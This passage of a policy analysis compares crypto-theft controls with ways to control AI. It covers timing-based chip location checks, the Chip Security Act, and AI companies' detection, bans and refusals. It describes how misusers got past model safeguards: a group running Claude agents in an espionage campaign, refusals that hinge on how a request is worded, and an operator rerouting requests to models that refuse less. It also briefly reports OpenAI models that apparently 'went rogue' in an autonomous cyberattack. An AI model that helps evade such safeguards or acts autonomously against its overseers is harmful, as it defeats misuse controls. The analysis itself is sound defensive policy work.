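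No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If a signal takes *t* seconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 300,000 × *t* / 2 km away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) puts it within 1,500 km. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
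|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Only the middle column gives a guaranteed maximum distance. Radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so the fibre figure holds only if the signal travelled by cable all the way. Cables bend, and network equipment and the chip add delay, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is usually much closer than 1,000 km.

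Any delay in a chip's reply makes the chip look farther away than it is. An operator can slow the reply deliberately, but can't make the chip look nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean that the chip has left the country or that the network is busy.

A fast reply is more useful when the landmark is far from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southern island province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a landmark in Bangkok would rule out very little, because the nearest part of China is only about 800 km away. To rule out China from there, the reply would have to arrive in a little over 5 milliseconds. A second landmark helps, because the chip must be within range of both, but Taiwan and northern Vietnam are so close to China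 that officials would need landmarks very near the data centres.

The method proves that whatever holds the key was close to the landmark at the time of the check. If someone managed to copy the key from a chip, a device near the landmark could respond in place of a chip in another country. The timing also can't show who owns or uses the chip, so chips in a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia with only Chinese tenants would pass every check.

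A chip that isn't connected to the internet can't respond to a timing check. Some chips are broken or in storage, and some data centres keep their machines offline for security. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond in a given month, officials would have 1,000 cases to explain, most of them probably innocent. Inspectors could visit the sites where the most chips failed to respond, so timing checks work best for choosing which sites to inspect.

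### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that Senate leaders planned to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of those two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

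On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Bloomberg expected the text within days. Congress hadn't passed the bill as of 5 December, but McGuire thought it likely to do so by the end of the year.

The most detailed recent text is an amendment for the House version of the defence bill from June 2026, by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final wording may differ. It would make the Commerce Department require every exported AI data-centre chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The department could choose from a menu:

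- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic declarations by a US company or another operator the department considers reliable, which in a US company's case must control the chips continuously, including their repair and disposal;
- timed signals ("pings") through a trusted landmark server.

The department could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. For example, it could accept declarations from Microsoft's data centres in Europe and demand inspections and pings from a new cloud company in Thailand. That flexibility seems sensible, but it also means the law could end up requiring very little.

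| Step in the June 2026 text | Deadline after enactment | If enacted on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and first mechanisms | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | Up to 2 years after that assessment | End of 2030 |

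The bill's requirements have loosened as it has moved through Congress. Rehman notes that the 2025 original allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms and provided that the department "shall" require stronger ones later, where the current text has "may". A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August required a mechanism that permits location verification. The version that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 required a final rule obliging companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include that duty. Rehman suspects industry pressure, which is plausible, though drafters also tend to add time and discretion when a bill covers technology that few people have used at scale.

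The reporting duty matters more than its place in the text suggests, because without it a company could notice that a thousand chips had stopped responding and tell nobody, much as OKX monitored Huione's money for months without stopping it.

The registry is also optional. The June text allows but does not require the department to record each exported chip's location and end-user, and to demand the information needed to maintain that record. Given how little Congress could find out about Megaspeed's chips, this looks like the provision most worth making mandatory.

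Two limits on the Act's scope would leave large gaps. It applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so chips already in Southeast Asian data centres would stay outside it until somebody transferred them. It also can't impose requirements on chips inside the United States, so someone could buy chips there without any tracking mechanism and smuggle them out. Nvidia could close this second gap by putting the same tracking software on every chip it sells, but the Act wouldn't require it to.

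The Commerce Secretary could also waive the requirements after deciding, among other things, that they unduly burden US competitiveness. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

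Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia told him something different in private. He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview, which Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster has an interest in the bill and admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

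Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's side on the basic point. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the software as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

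Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that delay-based location checks have been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. But a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the checks work against someone trying to fake a chip's location. To test that, a skilled team would be given the chips and timed as they tried to do it, with their spending recorded. The June text calls for a similar estimate from the department, of what it would cost to defeat each method at scale, but only as part of the assessment due after two years. That estimate would be more useful before the first rule is written.

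The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on these chips, including those of US allies. Any software that answers outside messages adds some risk, but software that can only sign a number adds much less than software that can accept commands or report what the chip is computing.

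*The Chip Security Act*, by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds to Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" by saying that the bill explicitly forbids them. This slightly overstates the bill's protections. The June text says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully undermines their cybersecurity. This keeps the Act from being a reason to demand such features, but it doesn't ban them, and the text preserves the department's powers under other laws.

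The June text also can't force companies to change their hardware for location checks. This makes quick adoption easier, since an update could add the software to chips already on the production line. But the checks would depend on how well the chips already protect their secret keys.

### After the alarm

Tether could freeze stolen tokens remotely, without knowing where the thief was. Under the Chip Security Act, an official who learned that 1,000 chips were in Shenzhen would have no similar way to disable them. The chips would keep working for years, and US police can't seize them in China.

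The official could still stop the next delivery. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of chips over a long period and kept receiving them after Nvidia had privately decided to stop selling to it. If a check had found chips missing after the first few shipments, the Commerce Department could have blacklisted the company, warned every reseller and started a criminal case while most of the chips were still unsold. Detection would have been useful even after a few months, whereas the stablecoin issuers had about an hour to act.

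Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to a freeze, because a smuggled chip without a valid licence would lose much of its value. But someone could also shut down a lawful customer's data centre by mistake or by hacking the licensing system, and foreign governments would have to trust whoever controlled it.

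## Can AI companies detect and cut off misuse of their models?

A company that hosts its own AI model already has the kind of off switch that Foster wants for chips. Every request runs on computers it controls, so the company can refuse to answer or close the customer's account. It can usually read the requests, so it knows much more about what a customer is doing than a cloud provider or crypto exchange does.

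Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of how it detects and cuts off misuse, and OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. All three have caught state-linked hackers or propagandists. But some of the misuse had gone on for weeks before they caught it, and banned users often come back.

### From a flagged request to a ban

Hosting companies use classifiers, programs that score requests or answers for signs of misuse. Some block the request immediately, while others only flag the account for review. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the blocking kind on its most capable models for ransomware development and mass data theft.

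Classifiers alone can't decide which accounts to ban, because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 1% of the innocent accounts. It would flag about 10,100 accounts, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be malicious. Either people have to review the flagged accounts, or the company has to make the classifier stricter and miss more malicious accounts.

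Harmful projects can also consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find ways around European export controls, asking for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

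Companies therefore also look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared internet addresses or payment details. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one customer, a French advertising agency, partly through their shared hosting. This method resembles the clustering of crypto addresses and can likewise group unrelated people by mistake, since thousands of them may connect through the same VPN, a service that hides a user's real internet address.

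Human investigators then work out who is behind the accounts, ban the accounts, and decide whom to tell. Some cases start with an outside tip, such as the one from All Eyes on Wagner that led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

An exchange that monitors transactions knows less than an AI company about its customers' purposes, but it has more options after a suspicious transaction. It can hold a suspicious deposit for days, and if the coins leave the exchange, anyone can follow them on the ledger. An AI company can't take back an answer or see what the customer does with it, so it gains more from refusing a request than from investigating it later. US exchanges must report suspicious transactions, while Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

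### Hackers who delegate to agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and breached a small number of them. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities.

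The hackers connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands as well as write them, to freely available hacking tools. Claude explored the victims' networks, exploited a flaw in a public web server, and used the keys it collected to get into other systems. People set the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data.

A company would struggle to find this group by counting suspicious requests. Guru and colleagues rated the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking on a scale from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 but used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, fewer than several accounts rated low-risk. The group differed in that Claude linked the steps together with little supervision. Lawful programmers also give Claude Code long jobs to do alone, so autonomy isn't a reliable warning sign either.

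In 2026, hackers also ran campaigns on other people's accounts. An API key works like a password for software that sends requests to a model, and companies sometimes leave their keys exposed in apps or public code. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist had 42 targets, mostly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of them.

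Anthropic also banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They had used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In both campaigns, the requests seemed to come from a legitimate customer, so identity checks on that customer would have found nothing wrong.

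State espionage continued too. Anthropic cut off a Russian operation whose methods fit public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products couldn't detect it. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began or when it noticed, but the hackers had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data by the time Anthropic acted.

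Banning an account also can't remove what the user has already built. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had simulation software that worked without Claude.

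### North Korea's job applicants and hackers

The public evidence on North Korea's use of hosted models is thinner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes bans on accounts used to prepare what may have been fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs. OpenAI couldn't tell where the users were, but their behaviour matched public descriptions of North Korea's IT worker schemes. Some may have been contractors, including people in the United States, hired to submit applications and operate hardware.

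Banning these accounts probably did little to hinder the schemes, because writing a CV takes minutes and any competing chatbot can do it. The hints about contractors in the United States were probably more useful, because police there can arrest them.

OpenAI also banned a group of Korean-language accounts that had tried to use its models to develop malware. It noticed that their activity overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against foreign embassies in South Korea. The users' working hours fit North Korea's time zone, but South Korea has the same time zone and language, so the evidence of North Korean involvement comes mostly from the overlap with Trellix's findings. OpenAI didn't attribute the activity itself.

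Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to look for security flaws. The same month, Google said it had for the first time found an attacker with a working exploit that it believed AI had helped develop for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that.

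North Korea's thieves are important to the crypto cases, but none of these accounts describes a model company catching them planning a large theft. The bans described here concerned job applications and malware.

### Copying a model through false accounts

Some customers want a model's answers mainly to train a competing model. In distillation, developers train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it covertly and at scale, usually through false accounts, because that company can then get much of the benefit without paying for the research.

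In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract the capabilities of its Gemini models, and said it had disabled the accounts involved.

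Public exposure didn't stop the Chinese companies. Anthropic's September report names seven of them, including all three from February. Published counts for five of the seven add up to about 190 million exchanges between March and July 2026, roughly 12 times the February figure. Better detection may explain part of the increase. DeepSeek accounted for 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July.

Alibaba ran the largest copying campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so it must have lasted at least 50 days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool and continued copying.

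The number of accounts matters because it determines how unusual each one looks:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

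A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would not have worked against Moonshot, whose accounts averaged about as many requests a day as a light user's. A few accounts may have been much busier than average, but a company generally has to link accounts to detect the campaign. Anthropic says it tries to attribute whole networks to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

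Some of the Moonshot traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its Kimi model. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Moonshot used a false account, so checking the account holder's identity would at best have revealed Moonshot, not the customer with the footage.

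SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account of its own that could be banned.

A company can't freeze transcripts once they have left, as it might be possible to do with stolen stablecoins, but it can make them less valuable beforehand. Developers who copy a model especially want its reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. Anthropic now provides a summary of this reasoning instead of the full text. DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to recover some of the original, and Anthropic is adding further defences. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation could produce large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies took, so even a campaign it cut short may have given the copier what it needed.

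### Bans and refusals

The clearest account of what happens after a ban comes from a biology case. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading the immune system. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. The research was due to take place at a military research institute.

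Investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations, and told governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, its customers kept reaching Claude through other companies.

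The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of it. This is displacement, as when Garantex's customers moved to Grinex, but switching models takes less effort than moving money to another exchange.

In several cases, refusing particular requests worked better than banning people. The classifiers blocked every exchange investigators found about the chikungunya grant. Another researcher, working on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with only two of the weakest Claude models, because the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic thinks the two weaker models provided mostly clerical help.

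The company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, which its staff thought were less well protected. Refusals apply to every account, including those the developer has never linked to anyone, but users can still try another company's model or an open-weight one.

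Refusals fail when a request has an innocent explanation. A customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the work aimed to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Blocking all such requests would also block vaccine research.

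OpenAI found in February 2026 that malicious users may rely on several companies' models at different stages of their work. Its October 2025 report described a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

Sharing information is the obvious response to users who move between companies. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps because the studio used those companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had got past app-store review. But in these accounts the companies share information after an investigation, whereas the Beacon Network alerts exchanges automatically. To send similar alerts, AI companies would need to agree quickly on which details identify the same user at each company, and users can change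 most of those details.

### Identity checks and stolen keys

AI companies increasingly ask for proof of identity only when a customer's behaviour or request gives them a reason. Anthropic's systems can require it from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or connecting from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and the company bans accounts that fail the check.

Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. Testing a company's defences involves much of the same work as attacking it, so Anthropic restricts certain requests but lets verified defenders make them. After its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Through such a programme, a company can ask where a researcher works and who oversees the laboratory, which a classifier can't determine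 from a single request.

These checks are easier to justify than identifying every user, because few people need help with live viruses or network intrusion. They resemble Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud providers, but depend on what the customer wants to do rather than how much compute it takes. The one-week job on a hundred rented chips was too small for any practical compute threshold, but one dangerous request to a hosted model is enough to trigger a check.

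False identities, resellers and stolen credentials weaken these safeguards, as they do at exchanges. One criminal group in Anthropic's September report was collecting verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, so a completed identity check doesn't prove who is using the account now. Checks on the buyer of access also don't cover the buyer's own customers. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company or its partner keeps no record of their requests, which leaves investigators little to examine later.

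Thieves want AI keys so they can resell them, get free computing and make their activity look like the owner's. The group that was collecting verified accounts also stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own.

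Companies have also gone to court. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group in federal court in Virginia for allegedly using stolen customer keys to access AI services on Microsoft's cloud, bypass their safeguards and sell the access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Seizing the website could interrupt the sales immediately, whereas a US judgment is hard to enforce against someone in Iran. A lawsuit also takes far longer than cancelling a stolen key, so it is mainly useful against people who sell access repeatedly.

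### How much do the companies miss?

AI companies report only the misuse they catch, so their reports can't show what share of all misuse that is. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are notable and novel, not typical. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the banned accounts, selected because investigators had enough detail about them.

Trends in detected misuse are hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to March 2026 to 56% in the second. Hackers may be getting more from AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Claude also graded one component of the risk score, the hackers' technical skill, and Anthropic's classifiers supplied part of another. Removing the skill component hardly changed the ranking,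 which suggests that Claude's grades had little effect on it, but this check doesn't address whether the choice of accounts skewed the results.

OpenAI's reports are even harder to use as measurements. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. It doesn't give the number of accounts or how long they were active before OpenAI banned them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced bans on accounts tied to Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

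AI companies also have their own interests in reporting misuse. WDBO reported that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after a researcher announced he was resigning over AI safety. Reporting that it foiled spies makes a company look vigilant, and reporting Chinese copying of its model makes the model look worth copying. But Anthropic also disclosed that an operator it had banned was back within days and that a missile group had got past its safeguards, and these admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing.

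Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributed to the Russian group. Trellix had independently seen activity like that of OpenAI's Korean-language users. But outsiders can't tell from these cases how many other hackers went undetected. With stolen crypto, analysts can see the total on the ledger, so they know that more than half of the Binance money was not frozen.

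Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had possible military or other harmful uses. This suggests that a steady flow of users gets past regional blocks. The search covered only users whom Anthropic could connect to an institution, so it may have missed others.

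Companies could estimate how many hacking groups they miss by comparing their lists, using a method from ecology for counting animals. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each look for groups that use both their services. OpenAI finds 40, Anthropic finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. OpenAI has then found 12 of Anthropic's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all such groups, there are about 100 in total. Together the companies found 58, so they both missed about 42.

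The estimate assumes that being caught by one company doesn't make a group more likely to be caught by the other. In practice, the companies exchange tips, and both are more likely to catch careless groups. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so it would be closer to a minimum. That would still be better than having no figure, as is the case now.

An outside laboratory could also test the companies directly, much as a sealed-wallet test would measure the error rate of tracing software. With the companies' consent, it would open accounts under a range of identities, stage misuse against its own systems, and record how many accounts each company caught, how soon, and whether it recognised the same team when it returned. The laboratory would also need to include ordinary security work, to measure how often the companies banned innocent users.

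Investigators who respond to break-ins see AI misuse from the victim's side. Google is unusually well placed to measure how often AI companies catch this misuse, because it hosts Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions. When Mandiant finds that hackers used a hosted model, Google could ask the model's owner whether it had already banned them. Google could then publish the percentage of these hackers who had already been banned each year.

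## Where does the comparison fail, and where is AI easier to control?

Google could work out that percentage only from its own files and with other AI companies' help, because AI has no public record like the blockchain, where anyone with an internet connection can count the coins stolen from Binance. AI is easier to control than crypto in some ways, mainly because chips are hard to make and hosted models never leave their owners' computers.

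| | Stolen coins | Diverted chips | Rented compute | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | Everyone, on a public ledger | Sellers and resellers | The cloud provider | The company hosting the model |
| What the record identifies | Addresses, and the coins' path from the theft | The last recorded buyer | The paying customer and the chip-hours | The account and usually its requests |
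| Who can refuse | Exchanges, stablecoin issuers, a few networks | Chip makers and resellers | The provider, at any time | The host, before each answer |
| What can be recovered | Coins, sometimes months later | Very little once the chips are in China | Only the unused time | Nothing already delivered |
| Where the exits are | Swapping services, mixers, private brokers | Front companies, Chinese-made chips | Front companies, less regulated providers | Other companies' models, open-weight models |

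### Outsiders can't check

A public ledger exposes careless companies as well as thieves, as ICIJ's reporters showed by tracing Huione's money to Binance and OKX accounts. If the same reporters suspected a data centre in Malaysia of renting chips to a blacklisted company, they would have no public record to check. The provider and its customer have the records, and neither has much reason to share them.

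A KYC duty for cloud providers would therefore need more inspection than the same duty for exchanges. Egan and Heim suggest spot checks and cash rewards for employees who report violations, as in banking. Rewards should matter more for compute, because an employee may be the only witness willing to report a violation.

Sastry and colleagues think most large data centres are easy to find by satellite, although owners could hide some underground or inside other industrial sites. Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips or what for.

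### Coins wait, but computing gets used up

Stolen coins can be frozen long after a theft, but compute can't be taken back once it has been used. Three weeks after the Binance theft, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to it, and whoever holds those coins could still lose them a year later by sending them to an exchange that freezes them. A compute provider can only refuse further use.

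How much a late response achieves depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose a provider takes ten days to investigate a customer. If the customer is training a model for 90 days, the provider can cut it off with 11% of the time used. A one-week job would have finished three days earlier. An hour was fast enough to freeze most of the stablecoins stolen from Binance, but someone who asks a hosted model a single question has the answer within a minute.

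The need for continuing access also works against people who misuse AI. A thief has to get past an exchange's security only once, but hackers who rely on a hosted model need it every day and have to find a way back after each ban. A thief who breaks into a crypto wallet leaves with the coins, whereas Sastry and colleagues note that owners can throw an intruder out of their computing systems as soon as they notice the break-in.

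The products of misused compute are harder to deal with than stolen coins. Blockchains stop anyone from spending the same coin twice, so a freeze deprives the thief of the money. But people can copy a trained model or a piece of malware without limit. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that once someone has trained a dangerous model, it may be infeasible to prove to other governments that every copy is gone. The weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

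### No cash-out stage

Crypto thieves have to turn coins into money, which gives investigators another chance to catch them, sometimes for months after the theft. People who misuse AI often have what they want, such as working malware, as soon as the model answers, and they don't have to take it to anyone who checks customers.

Some AI crimes can still be stopped at a later step, by another industry. Extortionists have to collect a payment, often in cryptocurrency. North Korea's fake job applicants need an employer to pay them, and somebody with the design for a virus needs laboratory supplies. The freezes and exchange checks described earlier therefore also help control AI misuse by profit-seeking criminals. But spies, propagandists and military researchers don't need to collect a payment, so the AI company or cloud provider may be the only one able to stop them.

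### Harmful and lawful work look alike

Computing is suspect because of its purpose rather than its origin, as with a coin, and purpose is hard to judge even for someone who can read every request.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI also gave it ten tasks with no malicious framing, which involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the model never refused one. The two sets of requests require heavily overlapping skills, so the refusals depended largely on how the request was worded.

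Defenders need hacking skills too. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 in July to contain an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's models. A filter that blocked every hacking request would have hindered Hugging Face as much as an attacker.

### Where AI is easier to control

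Hackers can usually find another crypto service when one closes, as North Korea's did after Sinbad, but a chip supplier is far harder to replace. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers in 2020, and that Nvidia had more than 90% of the data-centre GPU market. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

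Those shares are several years old, but Barnett wrote in August 2026 that a small number of factories still made virtually all high-end AI chips. Production of high-bandwidth memory, which the chips need, is similarly concentrated. A government that wants to know where new chips go can start with a few companies, and Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that have already been sold. Every year of untracked sales therefore adds to the chips that are hard to find. China's own chip industry is the main alternative to these companies, and the US has much less influence over it.

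Smuggled chips also lose value as leading models require more compute, whereas a launderer can hold stolen bitcoin for five years. Even if training compute doubles only every 12 months, the slower rate that Egan and Heim expected, a set of chips that could train a leading model in 90 days would need about two years to train a leading model three years later. A smuggler who wants to keep up has to keep buying chips, and every purchase is another chance to get caught.

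That argument applies only to keeping up with the leaders. For a fixed level of ability, chips become more useful with age, because better methods reduce the compute required. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. By the earlier calculation, training with 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 36,700 chips. If the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, reaching the same ability would take about 1,400 chips after three years. If it fell by a factor of 60, it would take about 600 chips after one year and 10 after two. Smuggled chips that are too old to win an AI race may therefore still be enough to build something that was considered dangerous when they were bought.

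Companies that host AI models have the most control over misuse, because they can refuse any request and usually log what customers ask. Binance, by contrast, said it can't block a deposit.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A user can avoid hosts by downloading an open-weight model. Like Tornado Cash, the model is software that nobody can switch off. The mixer needs a crowd to hide its users, so sanctions made it less useful even to people who ignored them. A downloaded model is harder to control in this respect, because it works just as well if everyone else stops using it.

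The usual objection is that open-weight models aren't as good. Researchers measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability and found that, on 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for releases since January.

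The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, looks at the newer GLM-5.3. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds that the gap depends on whether the test questions are public.

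| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
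| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

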